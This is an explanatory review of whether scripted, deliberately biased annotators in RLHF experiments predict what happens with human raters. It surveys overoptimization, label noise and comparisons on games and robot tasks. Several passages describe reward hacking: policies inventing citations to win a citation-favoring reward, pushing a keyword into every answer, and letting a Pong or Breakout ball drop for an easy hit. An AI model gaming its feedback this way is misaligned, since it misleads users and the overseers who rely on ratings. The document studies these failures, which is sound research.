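# Do experiments with scripted, biased annotators predict what happens with human raters?

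## What is a scripted annotator, and when do its results apply to people?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people prefer. Raters compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training then steers the first model toward outputs that the second scores highly. The method suits goals that people can recognize more easily than define, including most of what people want from a chatbot, but it also passes the raters' mistakes on to the model.

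Researchers who study raters' mistakes often replace the raters with a scripted annotator, a program that labels outputs by a fixed rule, often with a deliberate error built in. These experiments are cheap, and their results are easy to interpret. But people's errors don't follow a fixed rule. Raters disagree with one another, and the same person may check a source one time and skip it the next. How much a planted error reveals about a real group of raters is therefore an open question.

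### One annotator with one bad habit

A scripted annotator might be a program that always picks an answer with a citation over one without. It never checks whether the cited source exists. If both answers cite something, or neither does, it picks the more accurate one, using an answer key that the experimenter wrote.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer users' questions. They then collect raters' comparisons of answers and train a reward model on them to predict what raters would prefer. Finally, the language model (now called the policy) writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer makes high-scoring answers more likely. The modern version goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), where people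 compared video clips one or two seconds long to train game players and simulated robots.

The reward model gives each answer a single number, $r$. To get from numbers to choices, most RLHF work borrows the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking things by paired comparison. It gives the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

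Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores mean a coin flip, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible, by minimizing a loss that for each comparison is

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose the reward model at first scores a correct answer with no citation one point above a wrong answer with an invented one. The scripted annotator picks the wrong answer. The reward model had given that choice a probability of 27%, so the loss is 1.31. Once training has moved the wrong answer's score two points above the correct answer's, the loss falls to 0.13.

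The policy then trains against these scores, with a brake. Most implementations subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that the policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, measures how far apart the two models' output probabilities are, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Lambert derives the policy that does best under this objective: it multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Suppose the starting model cites something in 20% of its answers, and a citation is worth two points, all else equal. With $\beta = 1$ the best policy cites in 65% of its answers. With $\beta = 0.5$ it cites in 93%. The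 penalty limits how far the habit spreads, but it charges the same for drifting into good habits as into bad ones.

### When the score rises and quality falls

A policy exploits the feedback when it gains reward from an error in the feedback rather than from doing the task better. Here the easiest exploit is to add an invented reference to every answer.

The damage may not show at first. The starting model's answers with citations may be more accurate than its other answers, so early training could improve both accuracy and the reward model's score. Later, the policy runs out of legitimate ways to add references and starts making them up. In this stage, called overoptimization, the score keeps climbing while accuracy drops.

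Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the turning point without using people. They treated the scores of a large existing reward model, the "gold" model, as the truth. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and test smaller reward models. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold score. It rose and then fell as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the top-scoring one, the gold score follows $d(a - bd)$, which peaks at $d = a/2b$. For reinforcement learning it follows $d(a - b\log d)$. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the reward model, among other things. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping early and gave no measurable gain in gold score at a given $d$,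 though Gao et al. warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

In the gold experiments, the labels are right by definition, but the small reward model copies them imperfectly. More labels help with that, as Gao and colleagues found. The citation script produces labels that are themselves wrong. A reward model that copied them perfectly would still favor fake references, and more labels would only strengthen that preference, because the error is systematic and doesn't average out. Gao and colleagues name the gap between labels and what people actually want as the main thing their setting leaves out, and studies with planted errors are one way to study it.

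### Who stands in for the rater

A scripted rule is the simplest stand-in for a human rater. Christiano and colleagues ran one alongside their human raters. Their program always picked the clip with the higher true reward, so it made no errors. The citation script is the same kind of program with a fault added.

Another option is to prompt a language model to act as the rater, as in AlpacaFarm, a simulator of the whole RLHF process. The prompted model makes errors that nobody chose and nobody has fully listed. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, compared four language-model judges with human experts on the same pairs of cited answers. In one of their two datasets, people marked answers down when the citations in the text didn't match the reference list, as can happen when a model invents a source. The language models didn't penalize these mismatches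 as strongly, so in a study of fake citations they would be easier to fool than the people they replaced.

Researchers can also train the stand-in on human data. The gold reward model was trained on human comparisons before researchers used its scores as the ground truth, and Centaur is a language model fine-tuned on the results of psychology experiments. These stand-ins behave the most like people, at least on the kinds of choices in their training data. It is harder to know how they behave on outputs unlike any a person has rated, and a heavily optimized policy produces such outputs.

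Researchers plant errors even though real ones are plentiful, partly because human labels are expensive. The contractors who compared clips for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds per pair. At that pace, 100,000 comparisons would take roughly a hundred hours, and reading two long answers takes much longer than watching two short clips. Gao and colleagues also gave cost as the reason for using their gold model, and *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites their approach for the same purpose.

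The better reason to use a scripted annotator is that the experimenter knows the true score and can measure accuracy against it. If accuracy falls and the experimenter suspects the citation rule, they can delete the rule and repeat the run to see whether accuracy still falls. With human raters, the experimenter usually has no true score to compare against, and no way to remove one bias while keeping everything else about the person the same.

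### Four kinds of conclusion

In social science, external validity means "whether a causal relationship holds over variation in persons, settings, treatments and outcomes," a standard definition that EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity* borrows. *Elements of External Validity* (Egami and Hartman, 2023) uses similar categories of populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts. Replacing a scripted annotator with people changes the population. It can also change the treatment, because the treatment is the planted error and people may not make the same error.

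A finding can also hold only partly in a new setting. The trial-design chapter *Validity* separates cases where only the causal link recurs from cases where the effect is also the same size, and the appendix to *Elements of External Validity* treats the sign and size of an effect as separate problems. Conclusions from experiments on flawed feedback are worth separating into four kinds.

The weakest claim these experiments can support is that exploitation can happen. Mook (1983), in *In Defense of External Invalidity*, argued that artificial experiments are useful for this because "they show what can occur, even if it rarely does." *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) is a good example. It describes a policy built so that its better answers tended to contain the word "AI", with GPT-4.1, a prompted language model, ranking its outputs for helpfulness and harmlessness.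 Between answers that differed mainly in whether they contained the word, GPT-4.1 chose the one without it 79.4% of the time. Yet after training, the share of answers containing the word rose from 19% to 100%, because a label records which answer won but not why. People also did the labeling task. In 36.05% of the pairs they labeled, only the winner contained the word, and in 1.31% only the loser did. The figures for GPT-4.1 were 41.21% and 0.12%. This is decent evidence that people would produce the same kind of skewed data, though the training runs used GPT-4.1's labels.

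A stronger conclusion is that one training method suffers more than another. In the same experiments, the keyword rate reached 100% with reinforcement learning but only 60% with best-of-16 sampling. A ranking like this should hold for a different rater if the change helps or hurts every method alike. It could reverse if people notice the clumsy tricks that one method tends to find but miss the subtle ones that another finds. Even within a single artificial setup, the ranking can depend on how the methods are compared. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning overoptimizes more slowly than best-of-$n$ per unit of KL divergence, but that the two look much more alike when compared by reward-model score.

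Stand-ins have a poor record of predicting the size of an effect. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, review attempts to rerun social science experiments on language models. In the largest, covering 156 studies, the models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But they overestimated effect sizes, and depending on the model they produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. The error can run in either direction, so a simple correction factor won't fix it. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with American participants in tests of AI agents. On tasks where agents never succeeded with simulated users, they succeeded 30.8% of the time with real ones. On tasks where they succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, they succeeded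 39.0% of the time with real ones.

The last kind of conclusion, that a remedy works, may be the least likely to hold for people. A filter that strips out references before rating would completely correct the citation script's error. With human raters, the same filter would remove real sources along with fake ones and would not correct the raters' other errors. Testing a remedy on a planted error also makes success easier, because someone already knows which error to target.

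### What changes when people do the rating

The first difference between scripted annotators and people is the form of their errors, though people do resemble the citation script to some degree. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from users who compared answers by AI models with web search. Users tended to favor answers with more citations, and irrelevant citations counted for almost as much as supporting ones (Bradley–Terry coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285). These results are correlational, but an experiment in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) also found that citations raised participants' trust in an answer, even when the citations were random. Trust was lower when participants checked the citations.

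Still, the human preference for citations in *Search Arena* was much weaker than a scripted rule. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, so a one-unit (normalized) difference raises an answer's chance of being chosen from 50% to 55%. The script would choose the cited answer every time. Whether this gap matters depends on how hard the policy optimizes. If the bonus in the earlier calculation is 0.209 instead of 2, the share of answers with citations rises from 20% to 24% with $\beta = 1$, but to 94% with $\beta = 0.05$. A human-sized bias can therefore have much the same effect as a scripted one if $\beta$ is small and nothing else in the reward counteracts it.

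The error also varies across raters. The researchers who vote on *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. Hou and colleagues analyzed 12,249 of that platform's comparisons and found that extra citations *lowered* an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points per standard deviation, while a more diverse set of sources raised it by 1.8. Part of the contrast with ordinary web users may be statistical, because the analysis held source diversity fixed, so "more citations" often meant citing the same few papers again. But a policy trained on researchers' votes would still gain less from fake references than one trained on the script.

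A scripted annotator also applies the same rule to its first label and its hundred-thousandth, which a person may not. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list fading attention and time pressure among the causes of human error, and note that pay per example rewards cutting corners. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions can shift a whole dataset in one direction even when raters work independently. The paper presents this as a plausible, testable hypothesis, and the size of any such effect is still unknown.

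Finally, the policy may be more capable than the one in the experiment. Gao and colleagues used models from the GPT-3 family, judged them too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and cautioned that their curves might not hold for stronger ones. A stronger policy hardly matters with the citation script, which gives a garbled reference to a nonexistent journal the same credit as a real paper that doesn't support the claim. A human rater might well catch the garbled reference, but would have to open and read the real paper to find out that it doesn't support the claim.

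## How do people's rating errors differ from scripted ones?

The citation script makes one kind of mistake, but a program can make others. Earlier studies had relied on scripted annotators that never erred, like the one Christiano and colleagues used. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) considered these unrealistic, so for *B-Pref* they wrote a program with five adjustable faults. It compares short clips, and a robotics policy learns from those comparisons to walk or press a button.

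### Six scripted teachers

Every teacher in the benchmark starts from the true reward that the simulated environment gives at each time step. For a clip A that lasts $H$ steps, the program adds up the rewards, possibly giving less weight to the early ones:

$$G_A = \sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{\,H-t}\, r_t^A$$

If $\gamma$ is 1, all steps count equally. If it is 0.9, a reward ten steps before the end counts only 35% as much as one at the last step, which imitates a person who mostly remembers how the clip ended. The program then compares clips A and B with the Bradley–Terry formula and one extra constant:

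$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(G_A - G_B)\big)$$

Here $\beta$ is the rationality parameter, not the $\beta$ that sets the strength of the KL penalty. When $\beta$ is zero, the teacher picks at random. As $\beta$ grows, the probability that the teacher picks the clip with the higher total approaches 1. Two thresholds, $\delta_{\text{skip}}$ and $\delta_{\text{equal}}$, let the teacher skip a comparison or call it a tie, and $\epsilon$ is the probability that the program reverses its choice before recording it.

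| Teacher | Setting | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $\beta \to \infty$ | Always picks the clip with the higher total reward |
| Stoc | $\beta = 1$ | Picks at random, with odds that favor the better clip |
| Myopic | $\gamma = 0.9$ | Picks the better clip after discounting early rewards |
| Skip | $\delta_{\text{skip}} > 0$ | Refuses the pair if both totals fall below the threshold |
| Equal | $\delta_{\text{equal}} > 0$ | Calls a tie if the totals differ by less than the threshold |
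| Mistake | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | Picks the better clip, then reverses 10% of its labels |

Lee and colleagues changed one setting at a time to isolate its effect, and acknowledged that no single teacher may match real human behavior. They then trained two learning algorithms on two walking tasks and two manipulation tasks. Both algorithms did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal, whose labels are never wrong, and often did poorly with Stoc and Mistake. Skip and Equal were more useful than Oracle for training a four-legged robot to walk.

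Stoc and Mistake slow learning, but both are more likely to be right than wrong on any given pair, so their errors cancel with enough labels. A reward model that fitted Mistake's labels perfectly would put the better clip ahead by $\log(0.9/0.1)$, or about 2.2 points, in every pair. Only Myopic makes a systematic error, because it can reliably prefer a clip that starts badly and ends well to one with a higher total reward. Most of the benchmark therefore tests whether a method can cope with noise, which is a different problem from exploitation.

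### What the scripts hold constant

All six scripted teachers judge clips only by their true rewards, so a robot arm that only looks as if it has grasped an object gets no extra credit. Two copies of the same teacher behave identically, the program never gets tired, and the policy's past behavior doesn't affect later labels.

People can differ in all these ways, so the general case is a probability with four conditions:

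$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{pair},\ \text{rater},\ \text{rater's condition},\ \text{model's past behavior})$$

*An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (Gu, Masotto and colleagues, 2021) uses a formula of this kind for image labels, with the item and the rater as conditions. The third condition covers factors such as fatigue and stress. The fourth is included because a rater who has caught a model inventing references may check its next answer more carefully. For Mistake, the expression equals 0.1 under all conditions. For Stoc, it depends only on the gap in true reward between the pair.

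These conditions matter because two raters with the same average error rate can give a policy very different opportunities to exploit their errors. Suppose a rater gets 10% of comparisons wrong. If the errors are random, like Mistake's, the reward model scores the correct answer 2.2 points higher in every kind of pair.

Now suppose that in a tenth of the pairs, the wrong answer cites a real paper that doesn't support it. The rater prefers the wrong answer in 90% of these pairs and errs on about 1% of the others. The overall error rate is still about 10%, but in the pairs with unsupported citations, the reward model now scores the *wrong* answer 2.2 points higher. Training then pushes the policy toward unsupported citations, so the rater will be wrong about far more than 10% of the policy's new answers.

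### Where human mistakes fall

Image labeling offers some of the clearest evidence on how human errors are distributed, because researchers usually know the right label. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes such as truck, deer and ship. Three workers labeled each image, and the resulting dataset is called CIFAR-10N. About 18% of individual labels were wrong, and majority voting cut that to 9%.

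At least one of the three workers erred on 40% of the images. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 44%, so the errors clustered somewhat on the same images. The workers also chose "automobile" more readily than "truck", and "horse" more readily than "deer".

A script could copy those leanings with a table of how often people confuse each class with each other class. Wei and colleagues tested whether such a table would be enough. They divided the images in each class into five groups with similar visual features and calculated the confusion rates within each group. The rates were nearly the same across groups for synthetic labels generated from the table, but for human labels they differed by far more than chance would explain ($p = 1.8 \times 10^{-36}$). So the chance that a worker calls a deer a horse depends on the picture. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label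 Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) proposes a score for this kind of dependence, which is zero if every item in a class has the same confusion rates.

The error rate also seems to depend on who does the labeling and how. Gu and colleagues put it at about 4.8% in CIFAR-10H, another set of human labels for CIFAR-10 images, which is roughly a quarter of the rate among Wei and colleagues' workers. The comparison is rough because CIFAR-10H covers the test images rather than the training images, but both sets of images have the same classes and come from the same collection.

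The human errors also reduced accuracy more. Wei and colleagues trained a standard network on the human labels and on synthetic labels with the same class-to-class confusion rates. Its accuracy was 4.4 to 9.0 percentage points lower with the human labels, depending on which set of them they used. Most of the methods designed to handle wrong labels also did worse with the human labels, though usually by less, and one did slightly better. On a similar dataset with 100 classes, the standard network's gap was only 1.2 points, and several methods did better with the human labels.

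### Less harmful but harder to fix

Other studies seem to have found the opposite, that realistic errors do less harm than synthetic ones. In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) collected images from Google searches and asked people whether each image matched its label. They used the mismatches as realistic wrong labels, so the errors came from the search engine, not the raters. They then trained networks with 0% to 80% of the labels wrong.

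Averaged over these levels, networks trained from scratch on a 100-class task reached 64.9% accuracy with the web errors and 58.3% with random errors. On a task with 196 kinds of car, the figures were 77.7% and 53.8%. Reward models usually start from a pretrained network, and doing so here removed the advantage of web errors on the first task but not on the second.

But the web errors were harder to correct. Jiang and colleagues' remedy raised accuracy by 16.3 points on the 100-class task when half the labels were randomly wrong, but by only 2.4 points when the wrong labels came from the web.

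Wu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *NoisywikiHow*, found a similar pattern in text. Their models classified steps from how-to articles, such as checking the calories on food packaging, by which of 158 goals each step serves. A program, rather than annotators, made the errors that Wu and colleagues describe as real-world label noise. It found the steps that most resembled a step from another category and swapped in the similar step, leaving the label unchanged. The design draws on research into human mistakes, and the errors depend on the item, but NoisywikiHow compares a crude script with a more realistic one, so it can't show directly how human errors behave.

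At the same error rate, accuracy held up better with the lookalikes than with random errors, most visibly when 40% or 60% of the labels were wrong. Several remedies worked only on the random errors. Co-teaching, for example, trains two networks, each of which picks training examples for the other. It treats an example as probably mislabeled if the network gives its label a low probability. This clearly helped against random errors, but against lookalikes it did worse than ordinary training at most error rates, because the network gave the wrong labels about as high a probability as the right ones. SEAL, which corrects labels item by item, helped with both kinds of error.

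Realistic errors can be less harmful but harder to fix because they are close to the truth. If someone labels a deer as a horse, the network still learns something useful about four-legged animals. A script might label the deer as a ship, which teaches the network something false, but a filter can catch that label because it stands out.

On CIFAR-10N, human errors did more harm than synthetic ones, but Wei and colleagues used a more demanding script than Jiang's and Wu's teams did. Those teams used random errors, which turn a deer into a ship as readily as into a horse. Wei and colleagues' synthetic labels confused deer with horses at the human rate and differed from the human labels only in which deer they got wrong. Together, the studies suggest that human errors are easier to learn from than random ones but harder than errors drawn from a table of human confusion rates.

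The number of possible labels matters too. Gu and colleagues simulated raters by training a varied set of neural networks and having them label new images, so that the errors fell on images that were hard for the networks to classify. Most learning methods did better on these labels than on random errors at the same rate when there were 100 classes, but most did worse when there were two. Gu and colleagues attribute this to errors in two-class tasks clustering near the boundary between the classes, where correct labels are most important for training.

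A preference label also has two options, so the harsher result is probably the better guide for RLHF, although nobody in these studies trained a reward model. The rater picks either the better answer or the worse one, with no nearly correct option like labeling a deer "horse". A mistake does little harm if the two answers are about equally good, but more if one is much worse and only looks as good, since a policy in training can learn to produce more answers like that.

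Gu and colleagues also measured the distance between their simulated raters' labels and human labels, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. At the lowest of three error rates, the distance was 0.207 for random errors, 0.196 for errors drawn from a confusion table and 0.180 for the simulated raters. At the highest rate, it was 0.787 for random errors and 0.742 for the simulated raters. Gu and colleagues had to inflate the number of human mistakes to match the error rates, so the exact values mean little. Still, making the errors depend on the item closed only a small part of the gap between random errors and human labels.

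### Raters who contradict themselves

Unlike an image of a deer, a potentially harmful request may have no correct label, but researchers can still check whether each rater's judgments are consistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, using two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which people score AI outputs or prompts from 0 to 100.

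PRISM found 683 cases where the same person had rated nearly identical exchanges, and in 20% of them the two scores were at least 15 points apart. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. PluriHarms compared ratings of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, and 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls a harm score of 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

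A program like Mistake can imitate someone who slips at random. But in PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters also judged prompts to be less harmful, by an average of 13 points, and the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so a simulator couldn't reproduce them just by making one type of person less consistent.

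The implications of these numbers for RLHF are less clear. Part of the correlation could come from the scale, since a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing raters at random would also change some verdicts, and without an answer key nobody can tell whether the new verdicts are better.

A lenient rater who takes 13 points off every harm score would still choose the same answer in a head-to-head comparison, because that choice depends only on the gap between the two scores. Leniency would distort preference labels only if it applied more to some answers than to others. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

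### Conditions that affect a whole workforce

Working conditions could add another systematic error. The main example in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* is a workforce under sustained psychological strain, whose members start to favor replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation over ones that move on to practical help.

Researchers and journalists have documented strain among content moderators and people who label unsafe material, including repeated exposure to violent content, high workloads and little support. Reporting also shows that large AI companies rely on outside vendors, whose workers may share schedules, policies and tools. The paper acknowledges that there is little direct evidence about people who compare model outputs. It proposes that strain changes their choices, that it pushes many of them in the same direction and that training then amplifies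 the shift, but it doesn't measure any of these effects.

The paper calculates how large the effect would be under illustrative values, which are not estimates. Suppose that raters make 20% of the labels under strain, and that strain raises their chance of choosing the comforting reply by 15 percentage points. If raters would otherwise choose two replies equally often, the comforting one would then win 53% of the time, which is a reward advantage of 0.12 in the Bradley–Terry model. Like the mild preference for citations in *Search Arena*, this advantage could still change the policy a great deal if the KL penalty for drifting from the starting model were small. With a penalty coefficient of 0.05, the best policy's odds of writing the comforting reply rather than the other would rise elevenfold.

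Shared conditions would also make the shift harder to detect. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their labels carry about as much information as those of 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured this correlation among preference raters.

The paper's planned pilot wouldn't answer the question either, because it would compare three training stages of one open model to see whether the proposed measures of comforting style are reliable. The most direct test would be to check whether raters come to prefer validating replies as they see more distressing material, but that requires rater records that companies don't publish.

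### A remedy for biased labels

If errors depend on the pair, a reward model could give less weight to the labels that look unreliable. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this by giving each label its own rationality parameter:

$$\beta_i = \sigma\big(k(\theta - D_i)\big)$$

A language model reads the prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability $D_i$ that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The constant $\theta$ sets how high $D_i$ must be before the label loses much of its weight $\beta_i$, and $k$ sets how sharply the weight falls. The weight is near 1 for a label that looks clean and near 0 for one that looks biased, which then barely affects the reward model. The method accounts for the pair and the rater's choice, but not for who the rater was, what condition they were in or what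 the model had done before.

Horter and colleagues tested the method only on simulated biases, without human annotators. They took questions from two datasets about errors such as anchoring and the gambler's fallacy, and paired the correct answer to each with an answer that showed the bias. By default, they marked the biased answer as preferred in three out of four labels for every question, regardless of how tempting the error was.

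On the larger dataset, a model trained in the usual way on these labels answered correctly 1.8% of the time. With the varying parameter, it answered correctly 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training. This is a large effect for a method that can reduce a label's weight but never reverse the label. With three biased labels for every correct one, the correct answer prevails only if biased labels get, on average, less than a third of the weight of correct ones. When Horter and colleagues raised the ratio to five to one, accuracy fell to 53.5%, but the method still beat ordinary training.

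The method's success depended on whether the language model could recognize the bias. For the 21 types of bias that the language model detected with more than 85% accuracy, the trained model's accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points compared with ordinary training. For the four types it detected at close to chance, accuracy rose by at most one percentage point.

The detector also relied on information that real preference data wouldn't provide. Each pair contained a bias from a known list, and Horter and colleagues used 20 annotated examples of each type to correct the detector where it was consistently wrong. A human rater may prefer an answer with an unsupported citation just because they didn't open the cited paper. That may not involve any recognizable fallacy, and a language model that reads only the two answers can't tell whether the rater checked.

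## What happened when people replaced scripted teachers in games and robot tasks?

The most direct way to check whether a script can replace human raters is to train the same model twice, once on the script's labels and once on human labels. Researchers have mostly done this with video games and simulated robots, because these have a built-in score. The script labels clips using the score, people label them by eye, and researchers then use the score to grade both policies.

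### Slightly worse than a script, with exceptions

Christiano and colleagues compared human and scripted labels on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. On the robot tasks, 700 human labels were as useful as 350 to 700 scripted ones. On most of the games, 5,500 human labels worked as well as 5,500 scripted ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300. The researchers suggest that human labels sometimes did worse because contractors made mistakes, were inconsistent with one another, and worked at uneven rates, which concentrated the labels on narrow parts of the game. The uneven pace has nothing to do with judgment, since a script that answered on the contractors' schedule would have had the same problem.

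Small differences don't mean much, because each human result comes from a single run, while the scripted results average three or five. Christiano and colleagues also removed a penalty for large torques from the robots' scores, since nobody can see torque in a video. This probably made the script and the contractors agree more than they would have on the original tasks.

The clearest failure was in Qbert, a game about hopping around a pyramid to change the color of its tiles. The policy trained on human labels never learned to beat the first level. Christiano and colleagues think the 1.7-second clips may have been too confusing for people to judge. Scripted labels avoid this problem because they come directly from the game's points.

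On Enduro, a racing game, feedback from people worked better than feedback from the script. A policy that starts by acting at random rarely passes another car, so it has trouble discovering what earns points. The contractors tended to reward any progress toward passing a car, and the resulting policy outperformed one trained on the real score with the same algorithm. Something similar happened with Ant, a four-legged robot, after Christiano and colleagues told contractors to favor clips where it stood upright. In both cases, people departed from the score in ways that helped the policy learn, so disagreeing with a script is not always an error.

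### Mistakes or different goals?

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tried to work out why human labels sometimes did worse than scripted ones. Their policies learned nine games from expert demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons. Human labels beat scripted ones in Beamrider and did about as well in most games, including Qbert, but did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

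Even with perfect labels, the reward model may fit them badly, or the policy may fail to maximize the reward. Human labels add two more problems, because raters can make mistakes and can want something other than a high score. To separate these two problems, Ibarz and colleagues made the script mislabel pairs at random at several rates. The contractors' mistake rate was between 5% and 10%. If random mistakes explained the whole gap, a script with the same error rate should have done as badly as the contractors. In most games, errors at that rate had only a minor effect, although they did considerable damage in Montezuma's Revenge.

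One likely reason for the small effect is that the reward model already allowed for random mistakes. Ibarz and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, so they replaced the model's predicted probability $\hat P$ with

$$\hat P_e = 0.9\,\hat P + 0.05$$

The adjusted probability never falls below 5%, so one wrong label can add at most $-\log 0.05 \approx 3.0$ to the loss. Without the adjustment, that amount would have no upper limit, and the model might distort its scores to fit a single mistake. But the adjustment doesn't help when raters consistently want something different from the score.

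The contractors' preferences did differ from the games' scores. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized deaths, which don't lower the game's score, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. The policy exploited this preference, which no experimenter had planted, by sometimes letting the ball drop because the restart gave it an easy hit.

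It is less clear that the contractors were wrong, because some of them may have been following their instructions. Christiano and colleagues' instructions for Breakout began with "hit the ball with the paddle", and Ibarz and colleagues modeled their own instructions on that study.

Contractors also preferred clips in which the policy seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. The same tendency to reward progress had helped in Enduro, but here it created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the policy got stuck repeating fruitless movements.

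The division between mistakes and different goals is rough. The script's errors were random, but people probably make more mistakes on confusing clips. The test may therefore understate the harm from the contractors' mistakes. Ibarz and colleagues also don't explain how they distinguished a mistake from a difference in goals when they calculated the 5–10% rate.

### When the script misses the context

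In *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023), the human raters' choices were often better founded than the script's. The tasks involved an ant-like robot in a maze, robots that walk or hop, and a robot arm. The policies learned offline, from a fixed collection of recorded movements. In one pair of clips, the script favored the ant that was closer to the goal, even though it had flipped over, because the script only added up the benchmark's rewards, which don't account for flipping. The human rater chose the other ant.

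The researchers did the rating themselves, following instructions to mark down a robot that had fallen or was heading the wrong way. Much of the disagreement therefore arose because the instructions described the task more fully than the script did.

Kim and colleagues trained three kinds of reward model on each set of labels. One scored every moment separately, another took earlier moments into account, and the third, their own Preference Transformer, also learned how much weight to give each moment. The table shows the policies' average scores, which for the arm are success rates in percent. For the other tasks, a score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert.

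| Task | Labels | Separate moments | With memory | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant maze | Script | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| Ant maze | People | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Walking and hopping | Script | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
| Walking and hopping | People | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | Script | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 |
| Robot arm | People | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

On the walking and hopping tasks, the model with memory did best with scripted labels, but Preference Transformer did best with human labels. This change in ranking is a good example of how evaluations with scripted labels can be misleading, as Kim and colleagues warned.

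But this reversal depends on one of the four tasks in the group. On that task, Preference Transformer scored 39 with scripted labels and 69 with human ones, and the standard deviation across eight runs was about 30 with both. Without that task, Preference Transformer ranks first with either kind of label. The warning seems reasonable, but these numbers are weak evidence that the ranking really changed.

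An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, found another difference, this time in favor of human labels. They paired Preference Transformer's reward model with two offline learning algorithms, IQL and CQL. Scripted and human labels gave similar results with IQL, but performance with CQL fell sharply when scripted labels replaced human ones. They concluded that researchers shouldn't treat the two kinds of label as interchangeable.

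They didn't explain the drop. Both versions used the same reward model design, so the drop must have depended partly on how the policy was optimized. A researcher who tested only IQL could have concluded that the script was an adequate substitute. An and colleagues' proposed method, which trains the policy on preferences without a reward model, also gave similar results with both kinds of label.

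An and colleagues also found a bug that affects the maze scores in the table. The recorded movements are based on a new random goal in each episode, but the test environment always uses the same goal. After they fixed this, the score of a policy trained with IQL on the true reward fell from 62.0 to 1.5 in one maze. So we can't conclude much from the maze results about human and scripted labels either.

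### Disagreement that made little difference

In *MENTOR*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2024) compared human and scripted labels on two tasks, pushing a block with a robot arm and navigating four rooms. The labels differed in 10–20% of cases, but the policies trained on them learned at similar speeds. The researchers concluded that scripted labels could potentially replace human ones in their other experiments.

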